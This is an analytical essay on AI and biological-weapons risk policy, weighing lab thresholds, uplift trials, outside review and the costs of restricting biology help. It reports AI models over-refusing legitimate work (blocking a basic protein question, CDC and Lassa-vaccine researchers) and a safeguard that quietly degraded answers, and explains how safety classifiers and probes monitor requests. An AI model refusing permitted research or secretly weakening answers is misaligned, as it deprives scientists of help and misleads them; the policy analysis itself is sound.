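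OpenAI took a similar course. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI then classified ChatGPT agent as High. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that this meant OpenAI believed there was a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same standard to hacking when it announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached Critical.

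In 2025 both companies added safeguards before anyone had shown that their models could contribute to an attack. They in effect reversed the burden of proof, so a model needed restrictions unless someone could show it was safe.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) argues that waiting for a biological attack before choosing safeguards would be unacceptable, which is the main argument for restricting a model before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI also admits that its assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about how people would make weapons. This favours caution, because a reassuring result is weaker evidence if nobody knows how closely the test matches reality. The precaution can also be reversed. Kaplan said that Anthropic could return to lighter protections if further testing justified them.

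Critics object that this standard makes restriction the default, since no test can prove that a risk is absent. Hong and colleagues' 153-person laboratory trial estimated that AI made beginners 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but could not rule out a figure as high as 2.62. By a rough calculation, if 1.4 is correct, a trial would need at least three times as many people to be expected to rule out even a doubling. The model would be out of date by the time the results arrived. A developer that waits for such proof would restrict nearly every capable model.

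An anonymous biologist makes a related complaint in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, accusing Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence. The biologist fears that governments will respond with rules that hold back new treatments. The post also claims that Claude Fable 5's filters at release would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. One person's account cannot establish how often that happened, but the wider worry has some support. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for one model without being sure that it had crossed the threshold, and now commits to keeping protections at least that strong. Later models probably did cross the threshold, though, so the evidence now partly supports the precaution.

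Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that developers' assessments create a false sense of security because they rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and on inadequate benchmarks. If they are right, a developer should distrust its own test results when they show little risk.

Failing to rule out a danger is a good reason for a narrow, reversible safeguard with few downsides. It is a much weaker reason for blocking large parts of biology, because that standard doesn't account for the restriction's downsides.

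### Weighing the danger against the cost

A decision rule that includes the cost would be to restrict a model when

(added probability of attack) × (harm) × (share the restriction prevents) > (benefit lost).

As an invented example, suppose that attacks would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without AI. That could mean a one in a thousand chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. Suppose also that a safeguard stops 70% of the added danger from AI. The table uses the low end, central estimate and high end of Hong and colleagues' result for uplift.

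| Uplift | Expected deaths with unrestricted AI | Change due to AI | Deaths averted by the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 740 | −260 | No gain |
| 1.4 | 1,400 | +400 | 280 |
| 2.62 | 2,620 | +1,620 | 1,134 |

If the safeguard also delayed treatments that would have saved 500 people a year, it would be worthwhile at an uplift of 2.62 but not at 1.4. People who restrict any model whose harm they cannot rule out are in effect using the bottom row, while those who wait for proof of harm are using the top row.

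A better method is to weight all three estimates by how likely they are. If the low and high estimates each have a one in four chance of being right and the central one has a one in two chance, the safeguard averts about 424 deaths on average, counting the top row as zero. That is more than the central estimate of 280 because the high estimate is much further from the middle than the low one is. Uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for a safeguard, but not as much as the worst case would suggest. The safeguard still would not be justified if it led to the loss of 500 lives, but it would be if it led to the loss of 300.

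The uplift figures measure how much AI helps a beginner succeed at a laboratory task, not how much it raises the probability of an attack. The effect on attacks could be smaller, because AI may not help with the other things an attack needs. It could also be larger, because gains at several stages multiply. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three stages, overall success would be about 2.7 times as likely. AI might also encourage more people to try, which a trial with paid volunteers cannot measure.

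The baseline, meaning the chance of an attack without AI, matters even more than the uplift. In the example, raising the uplift from 1.4 to 2.62 multiplies the benefit of the safeguard by about four. But the historical record is consistent with a yearly chance of a pandemic attack anywhere from one in a million to 9%, and raising the baseline from the lowest to the highest of these values multiplies the benefit by 90,000. Two people could therefore agree about every AI trial and still disagree about whether to restrict a model, because they hold different beliefs about the baseline.

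The share that a restriction prevents depends partly on whether other companies offer equally capable models without a safeguard. If two thirds of the people whom a safeguard stops can switch to such a model, the share falls from 70% to about 23%. At an uplift of 1.4, deaths averted fall from 280 to 93.

Both companies' policies allow for this. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever others did. It argued that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace. The argument is consistent with the decision rule, but any company could use it as an excuse,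 and if they all did, none would restrict anything.

### A test with the rules set beforehand

The decision rule needs an estimate of uplift, but developers have measured uplift in ways that are hard to compare. Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tried to standardise the measurement in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They set the rules for a trial in advance, then applied them to an unreleased model.

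For chemistry, biology and radiology, participants needed at least one relevant university-level course but could not have completed a degree in the subject. There was no minimum course requirement for nuclear weapons. The researchers vetted more than 2,000 registrants and ended up with 527 usable participants.

Each participant wrote a plan on paper for a fictional attacker with a fixed budget, covering stages from obtaining materials to avoiding capture. In most scenarios the attacker aimed to cause 100 or more casualties, and the nuclear scenario involved smuggling material.

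The researchers divided participants into three groups. One wrote a plan using ordinary internet tools, one used the AI model, and one wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. The researchers compared people who started with AI to people who started without it to see whether the model helped create a plan, and used the revised plans to see whether it helped improve one. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in attackers' operations scored each plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing which plans had involved AI.

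Gupta and colleagues called AI's effect "material uplift" only if the improvement was statistically significant, after correcting for the large number of comparisons, and was at least 10% of the scoring scale. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones.

The researchers would declare the threshold crossed only if three further conditions were met. At least 10% of the model's instruction had to reach the standard of an expert teacher, and more than 70% of AI-assisted plans had to involve scientific or technical instructions. Experts' estimates of the plans' chance of success had to exceed a figure derived from the record of real attempts.

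Only radiological weapons met all the criteria. The model gave expert-level instruction in every field, from 19% of cases in biology to 69% in chemistry, so that measure was little help in telling the dangerous fields from the others. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and the researchers report that the model was below the thresholds when they retested it.

The radiological result is awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has a threshold for radiological weapons. It suggests that a biological test is a poor guide to the other fields. It does not show that radiological weapons are the greatest danger, because nobody carried out any of the plans, the experts could only estimate whether they would work, and Tin and colleagues' database records no deaths from radiological weapons.

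The 10% rule can also miss serious risks where success is rare. On a scale from 0 to 100%, it requires an improvement of at least ten percentage points. The lowest set of ratings gave AI-assisted biological plans a 7% chance of delivering a weapon, so the increase could not have reached ten points even if plans written without AI had scored zero. But a rise from 1% to 7% would make success seven times as likely, and a single successful biological attack could be catastrophic. A rule that also used relative increases would be safer in such cases.

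The framework puts the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, while the standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 puts it on whoever wants none. Hong and colleagues' result would fail the framework's first test because it was not statistically significant, but it would lead to restrictions under Anthropic's standard because it could not rule out that AI more than doubled a beginner's chance of success. Setting the rules in advance prevents a company from choosing them to suit its result, but someone still has to decide whether to guard more against restricting a safe model or leaving a dangerous one unrestricted.

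### Triggers agreed in advance

Thresholds are one form of what Anthropic calls an "if-then" commitment, in which a company says beforehand what it will do if a model reaches a certain ability. Participants in a workshop held by RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended the same approach for biology, which they thought would let people act in time even where nobody could calculate the full risk (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, 2025).

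In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) proposes triggers based on events outside the AI company. He recalls that in 2023 officials told him H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the signal to act. Hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised against alerting the president. The agreed trigger prevented a false alarm, and it would also have prompted the team to act if the virus had been spreading.

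Panjabi suggests three triggers for AI and biology. The first is evidence that someone without advanced expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required an expert. The second is an order for a dangerous AI-designed genetic sequence, or an attempt to run one through an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He pairs these triggers with independent testing before release, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider screening by companies that sell DNA or laboratory services.

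These events are closer to an attack than a test score is, so they would be stronger evidence of danger. But the responses would have to be in place before anyone could detect the events. People would need the tracing tools to notice that AI had designed a sequence, and screening to see the order. His proposal is therefore more useful as a list of things to build now than as a set of conditions to wait for.

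Actual misuse is hard to recognise, so it is a less obvious trigger for restricting a model than it might seem. In one of the five cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, a user linked to a military research institute wanted to make a virus more transmissible. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the company stressed how hard it is to establish intent in biological research.

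A trigger also loses much of its value if the company that set it can change it. Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 in May 2026, two days before it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, while the new wording requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new wording is more specific but seems harder to meet, since a model could greatly help such a team without replacing a leading specialist. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify precisely which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

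### Who should judge?

Developers currently judge their own models. They have access to the unreleased models and know the most about them, but they also lose money if they hold a model back.

The determination for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the difficulty. Researchers outside Anthropic examined the published evidence and agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2, but they criticised how the company had reached that conclusion. Anthropic had relied mostly on the judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. The critics also estimated that human participants in one automated test had received two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the test may have underestimated the model. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given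 outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks.

A company can also misjudge how well its safeguards work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that a later check found no clearly malicious use, but that Anthropic raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Under the decision rule, the filters' share of prevented harm on those platforms was zero during that time. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error, but an outside inspector might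 have found it sooner.

Outside reviewers sometimes publish criticism of a developer's work that the company's own committee probably would not. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research (METR, 2026). The reviewers wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," and cited problems such as the small sample in a staff survey.

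In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, describes METR's terms. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and office space but cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined passages from METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can object publicly to a removal.

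SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has much less freedom. It is in the lowest of three access tiers, where reviewers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. METR's *Updates* list two reviews of the same report, published on 20 October and 5 November, but they cover misaligned AI and automated research. The reviewers with the most access are therefore working on risks other than chemical and biological weapons.

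The reviewers' independence is also a problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. CNA reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. SecureBio has a smaller conflict of interest, since it wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks developers use most often.

Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Governments could require this by law. In the meantime, developers could give reviewers of biological risk the access that METR already has, and let them report before a model's release. Anthropic has said only that it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights once the current review is over.

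## What do science and medicine lose when AI is restricted?

Deciding whether a restriction is worthwhile requires an estimate of the benefit lost as well as the danger reduced. Nobody seems to have published a systematic estimate of the lost benefit, so a rough one has to be based on what AI has already done for biologists, how much of that work is likely to reach patients, and what happened to researchers when a model refused to help them.

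### Results so far

Many modern medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body. Designing a new protein that does this has usually taken specialists months for each target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which two of the company's own models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. Staff gave the models long instructions, internet access and publicly available protein-design software, then left them to work for a day or two. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

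Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one working design. When the models handled many targets in one session, about 27% of Mythos Preview's designs and about 23% of Opus 4.8's succeeded, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. A laboratory would need to make about 38 proteins to get ten working binders at Mythos Preview's rate, and between 67 and 100 at the typical rate.

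The laboratory measurements deserve some trust because outside companies made them. The comparison with human designers is weaker because Anthropic chose the targets, many of them standard benchmarks that researchers have studied for years, and took the typical rate from a public database of other people's projects. None of the models' 90 designs for one large bacterial protein had confirmed binding. Anthropic also acknowledges that small binding proteins are not a standard kind of medicine, and that finding a binder is only the first step towards a drug.

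Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two specialised genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Bacteriophages might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, though curing a patient is much harder than killing bacteria in a laboratory.

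Anthropic claims other successes for its own model, Claude. It says Claude helped its researchers work out the first 3D structure of a vault particle (a large hollow structure) from prokaryotes, the group of simple cells that includes bacteria. It also says a research version of Claude designed molecules that bind to scorpion neurotoxins and might be a starting point for an antivenom.

None of these results is a treatment. Drugs that AI helped discover have entered human trials, but most drugs that enter trials fail, so the number of such drugs is weak evidence of benefit. The Belfer Center stresses that a prediction about a new drug remains uncertain until laboratory and clinical tests confirm it. RAND's Steph Guerra, who has a doctorate in cancer research, describes cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease as hopes in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). So far, the best-supported benefit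 of AI in this field is saving researchers time and failed attempts early in a project.

### Are ideas or experiments the bottleneck?

Time saved early in a project may not bring the finished medicine any closer, because a faster analysis helps only if someone is ready to use it. In a small example from Anthropic's announcement, Claude Opus 5 was given the raw data from two routine checks on a compound's identity and purity. It finished both in under 25 minutes and closely matched the laboratory's own results, which had been reported four days after the first measurement. But the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on processing for one check, and a report on the other about two hours after the sample went into the machine. For most of the four days, the work was presumably waiting for somebody to get to it.

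The anonymous biologist whose June 2026 essay Cremieux published thinks that progress throughout medicine depends on slow experiments with living things, which extra intelligence can't replace. There are about 10<sup>60</sup> possible drug-like small molecules. The perfect drug for a disease may be among them, but no amount of reasoning would lead straight to it. Inventions also depend on other inventions. Nobody could have built an MRI scanner in 1925, however much they spent on medical research, because it needed reliable supplies of liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers.

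The essay is partly a reply to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has written that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace many slow steps in clinical testing. He suggests that AI could predict which drugs are toxic, choose doses more accurately, and provide simulated comparison groups so that trials need fewer patients. The biologist answers that a late-stage trial costs about $100 million, so companies already choose doses with great care and have little left to gain. They also already know about simulated comparison groups, which are hard to construct and less convincing than randomly assigned ones.

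Several other sources agree with the biologist that physical work is important. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), two epidemiologists expect AI to speed up vaccines and diagnosis, but they also expect laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Kaelber, a bioengineering researcher, thinks manufacturing and animal tests probably cost the most (*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026). Even Anthropic acknowledges that testing designs in a laboratory still takes weeks, and that faster drug development in many respects depends more on "policy and operational bottlenecks" than on better science.

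Past experience also shows that better tools do not guarantee more medicines. Computers and laboratory methods improved enormously between 1950 and 2012, yet the Belfer Center reports that the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. That is roughly a hundredfold fall over the period.

In an invented example, a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years for design and eight for experiments, trials and approval. Halving the design time with AI would bring the drug to patients one year sooner, and even instant design would save only two years.

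But AI might also help researchers choose what to test. If better predictions raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even though no single trial would end sooner. Kaelber similarly sees the main gain from AI in protein design as a higher share of designs that work. Whether that gain carries over to trials is unknown. A protein can bind tightly to its target and still have side effects, or fail to help the patient because the target matters little in the disease. The bottleneck argument is fairly convincing about speed, but it does not settle whether AI could raise the success rate.

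If the argument is right, AI companies promise too much, and science and medicine would lose less from a restriction than those promises imply. The biologist still objects to restrictions and says that AI could save millions of lives. Both positions can hold if the benefits build up over decades, as the essay suggests they might. A delay of a few weeks would then do little harm, but a restriction lasting many years could do a great deal.

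Slow trials and regulators hold back cures more than they hold back attacks. A new drug must help patients without harming them and must satisfy a regulator, while an attacker who copies a known agent needs no new discovery and no approval. This makes the biologist's other argument about the bottleneck less convincing. The biologist plays down the danger on the grounds that if biology advances only as fast as experiments allow, dangerous abilities should appear gradually, and governments can respond to them as they appear.

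### Should developers have to prove a special danger?

The biologist's main argument is that all technology is dual use, so anyone who wants strong government regulation of AI should have to show that its harms and benefits are "uniquely imbalanced". Companies usually build products because customers want them, and most such products have turned out not to need rules in advance. The rules that Amodei cites as models, such as those for aircraft, are familiar only because they survived. The US government once listed cryptography as a munition, but few people now remember those controls because they did not last.

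The biologist also complains that outsiders cannot check the evidence, because Anthropic publishes scores from its biological risk tests but keeps the contents secret. The biologist therefore examined BioMysteryBench, a data-analysis test that the company lets people inspect. One question asked which human organ some data came from, but the genes were from a mouse. Several other questions seemed to have wrong or ambiguous answers. The biologist spent only about an hour on this and admits that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. Errors in a data-analysis test strengthen the case for outside review, though they do not show that the secret tests are also flawed.

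The demand for proof is reasonable when a government proposes to restrict a whole field, but it is too strict as a general rule. A restriction can do more good than harm even if the technology's balance of risks and benefits is not unusual. The essay's own case is also incomplete, because it does not estimate the medical benefit lost. Its sponsor, Mechanize, sells training tasks to AI developers, and the essay relies partly on Mechanize's articles. This is a reason to check the argument, but not to dismiss it.

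### What would a delay cost?

To estimate the benefit lost to a restriction, we would need to know how many lives a treatment would save each year and how long the restriction would delay it. As an example with invented numbers, if a future treatment would save 10,000 lives a year and reached patients 30 days late, about 820 lives would be lost (10,000 × 30/365).

Delaying an AI model by 30 days would lead to the same 820 deaths as delaying the treatment by 30 days only if every day of the model's delay added a day to the project. If just 5% of the model's delay carries over to the treatment, the treatment arrives a day and a half late, and the number of deaths falls to about 41. The table shows the deaths for other percentages, and for a restriction that keeps a model away from the project for a year.

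| Share of the delay that reaches patients | Lives lost from a 30-day delay | Lives lost from a one-year restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 50 |
| 5% | 41 | 500 |
| 50% | 411 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 822 | 10,000 |

Doubling any input doubles the estimate of lives lost, but some inputs are much better known than others. A developer knows how long it held back a model, and health researchers can estimate how many lives a treatment saves once it exists. The share of the delay that reaches patients matters most because nobody knows it even roughly. It could be close to zero for a team waiting for trial results, and close to 100% for one that cannot choose a molecule without the model.

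Drug companies can best measure this share because they keep dated records of each stage of a project. A company could take similar early projects, randomly give half of them a new AI model, and compare how long each project took to reach its next milestone. Learning whether the time saved lasted until approval would take many years, but results from the early stages would still be better than a guess. AI developers would have to provide the model without its usual restrictions and record how teams used it.

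The share of the delay that reaches patients could decide whether a restriction is justified. In the invented example for the decision rule, which compares harm prevented with benefit lost, a safeguard averted about 424 deaths a year on average. If that safeguard also kept the model from helping with this one treatment, it would do more good than harm only when less than about 4.2% of the delay reached patients. Two people who agreed about the danger of an attack could still disagree about the safeguard if one thought the share was 2% and the other thought it was 10%. The calculation covers only one treatment, and the loss would be twenty times as large if the safeguard kept the model from helping with twenty equally valuable ones.

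### Reported cases of blocked research

Several reports describe AI models refusing to help with legitimate work, but most give little detail. The Next Web states in a single sentence that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. It does not say what they asked, how long the block lasted or whether it affected their response.

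If this was the May 2026 cruise ship outbreak, AI was probably not the CDC's main problem. Fortune (2026) reported that experts in other countries were doing most of the work and outside specialists criticised the CDC for being largely absent. Experts also said the outbreak had not grown out of control because hantavirus does not spread easily. The block may have wasted the researchers' time, but there is no evidence that it caused any deaths.

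After a resurgence of Lassa fever, a viral disease, the Nigerian government asked scientists to develop vaccines. One vaccine researcher in Nigeria reported asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese system, for help comparing the country's strains to choose which to base a vaccine on. By the researcher's account, ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek gave much more help, and the researcher now has designs ready to test in the laboratory.

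The refusals therefore did not stop the project, and they did little for safety because the same person got the help elsewhere. It is too early to tell whether DeepSeek's advice was good, and a worse model could delay the laboratory more than the refusals did. The researcher supports safeguards but doubts the value of restrictions that send people from one company's model to another's.

Sørensen writes in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that the restrictions also affect hobbyists. Her example is SpliceCraft, a program for designing plasmids, the small loops of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. She says the program can no longer use a leading AI model because of Anthropic's limits on biological work. She does not estimate how many people this affects.

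The broadest evidence comes from NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), in which interviews suggested that model safeguards "often restrict benevolent use". Interviews with several people are better evidence than one complaint, but without a count, "often" could mean one request in five or one in five hundred. Some experts also noticed that AI companies were connecting their models to outside biological tools less aggressively than before, possibly out of caution. A count of refused requests would miss that loss, because a model can't refuse to use a tool it was never connected to.

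Anthropic's protein experiment comes closer to measuring the loss. The company's leading model, Claude Fable 5, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8, according to a Financial Times article in the Irish Times (2026). In the experiment, about 23% of Opus 4.8's designs worked, four percentage points fewer than for the more advanced Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 also designed working binders for TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, which Mythos Preview failed to do. On this task, a scientist whose request goes to Opus 4.8 might lose little, if that model answers.

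One task cannot represent all of biology, and Mythos Preview is not the same model as Fable 5. Mythos Preview also did better, at 35%, when it worked on one target at a time, but Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 that way on only three targets. Developers could still run the same comparison on other common research tasks and publish the difference, which would show how much scientists lose when they have to use an older model.

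They could also contact a random sample of the users whose harmless requests a model refused and ask what happened next, because developers have records of the requests but only the researchers know how the refusals affected their work. A researcher who got the answer from a colleague in ten minutes lost very little, but one who abandoned a project may have lost years of work.

### Who bears the cost?

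Large drug companies have the most ways to work around an AI's refusal. They already have rules for handling dangerous biological material, and Amodei has said Anthropic could "piggyback" on those rules when deciding how to give scientists access. That is a sensible way to reduce risk, but a small laboratory may have no formal system that an AI company would recognise.

Large companies can also do more of the work themselves. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude mostly operated design software that anyone can obtain. A company with computational biologists can run the same software without Claude, though it may take them days or weeks. A laboratory without these specialists may not be able to run it at all, so it loses more from the same refusal. Removing the restriction would still not make the two equal, because each of the sessions with many targets could use up to 12,500 hours on advanced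 Nvidia processors, which would cost $25,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

Researchers in poorer countries can face both problems, and they often study diseases that receive little attention elsewhere. One team's delay may hardly affect when patients get a cancer drug that many teams are working on, but it is likely to have more effect on when they get a Lassa fever vaccine that only a few are working on. More than 100 researchers raised a similar concern in the journal *Science* in February 2026, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). They want governments to limit access to a narrow range of sensitive pathogen data without excluding scientists from less wealthy institutions or countries.

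Restrictions are especially likely to affect scientists who defend against epidemics, wherever they work, because their questions about viruses most resemble an attacker's. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-Rosalind, its restricted model for the life sciences, to selected US government and allied partners and to vetted developers of defensive tools. One user, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is applying the model to vaccine development against an Ebola strain that has no licensed vaccine. The programme has not yet shown that the model speeds up such work. If it does, denying similar help to other vaccine researchers would leave people more vulnerable to natural outbreaks and to the deliberate ones that the restrictions are supposed to prevent.

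## Can a safeguard tell weapons work from ordinary science?

A good safeguard would let an AI model help a vaccine researcher but not an attacker, even though the two may ask almost the same question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work would have looked like a request for help isolating a toxin, and would have differed only in the scientists' intentions.

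### Refusals, partial answers and classifiers

The most basic safeguard is to train the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers give the model many examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, and adjust its parameters until it responds as they want. It can then apply the same pattern to new requests. Because the model reads the whole conversation and can open attached files, it can sometimes detect a danger that the wording of a request hides. But developers can't easily change what it refuses without retraining it, which may alter its behaviour on other subjects.

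A model can also answer part of a request, as GPT-5.5 did when it discussed ideas with SecureBio's scientists but withheld practical detail. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did well on the protein-design tasks it attempted but refused the highest-level planning steps, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Partial answers are more useful to a student who wants an explanation than to a working scientist, who usually needs the detail.

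Partial answers can also mislead people who don't know they are partial. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it quietly weakened the model's answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced AI models, as Fortune (2026) reported. After an outcry, the company replaced this safeguard with a visible switch to a weaker model. Fable 5's biology safeguards were visible from the start. Hidden ones could have been worse for science, because a researcher might have spent weeks in a laboratory testing deliberately poor advice.

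A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that reads the request, the model's answer or both and scores how likely they are to fall in a restricted category. If the score passes a cut-off, the system blocks the answer or sends the request to a weaker model. Anthropic builds a classifier by writing a "constitution", a set of rules describing restricted and permitted content, and training the classifier on examples based on those rules. The company can later change the rules and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

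Checking every request thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so some systems do it in two stages. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 has a probe that monitors the calculations inside the model as it processes each request. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the request and the answer. These checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of past conversations, so a harmless question can trigger a safeguard because of something else in the conversation.

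Lowering a classifier's cut-off catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, the classifier has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it can't do that where the two look identical.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company was no longer sure this was enough. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, gives two reasons: well-funded groups might want help with risky biological research, and the newest models were better at doing real scientific work.

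An exercise in the *System card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows what worried the company. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners. Six teams each planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in using AI, and three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist produced better and more feasible plans than any of the teams with one. The teams had 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken about 72 working days without AI.

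There were only six teams, and none worked without AI, so chance could explain much of the result. But if the model can replace a specialist in defending a crop, it might also replace one in planning an attack. Much of that work would look like ordinary biology, so a classifier trained to find questions about weapons could miss it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. In its apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these questions instead, and users saw a notice about the switch. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". Developers who had connected their own software to Fable 5 received a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. A harmless question blocked by mistake could therefore get a somewhat weaker answer in the apps, but could stop a developer's program from working if it had no fallback.

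Complaints began almost at once. A journalist who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" was switched to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, although Fable 5 answered the same question normally soon afterwards. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" alone triggered the safeguard, and that another user asked Anthropic to allow the model for laboratory management software that did no research. Some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

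The classifiers also made it harder for outsiders to test the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's programming tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

Anthropic said that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback. That is good news for the average user, but it is little help in judging how often biologists encounter fallbacks. If 3% of sessions were about biology, all of them could have involved a fallback and the claim would still be true.

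The company knew that the safeguards were too broad, but argued that the alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. For people outside biology, releasing the model early was clearly better than waiting. Even biologists lost little at first, because they would not have had Fable 5 during the wait either. The argument weakens the longer a broad block lasts. Once most customers have the model, its developer has less commercial reason to quickly improve the classifier for those still blocked.

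### The August revision

Anthropic loosened the safeguards on 7 August, about two months after launching the model, which was suspended for part of that time under US export controls. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training examples, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

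In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier triggered about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Students, doctors, and patients asking about symptoms or laboratory results could now use Fable 5 much more freely. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design and sent them to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It also kept what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" by blocking requests that are very likely harmless but resemble restricted ones.

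Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised researchers access through a separate programme. The revision therefore helped the general public far more than it helped the scientists whose discoveries are the main argument for using AI in biology.

The 85% figure measures how often the classifier triggers, not how often it is wrong. A developer could cut fallbacks by 85% with a better classifier, or by raising the cut-off and letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the new version is better at recognising subtle differences, and detailed rules about permitted uses would probably have that effect. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic published no false negative rate (the share of harmful requests missed) for either version.

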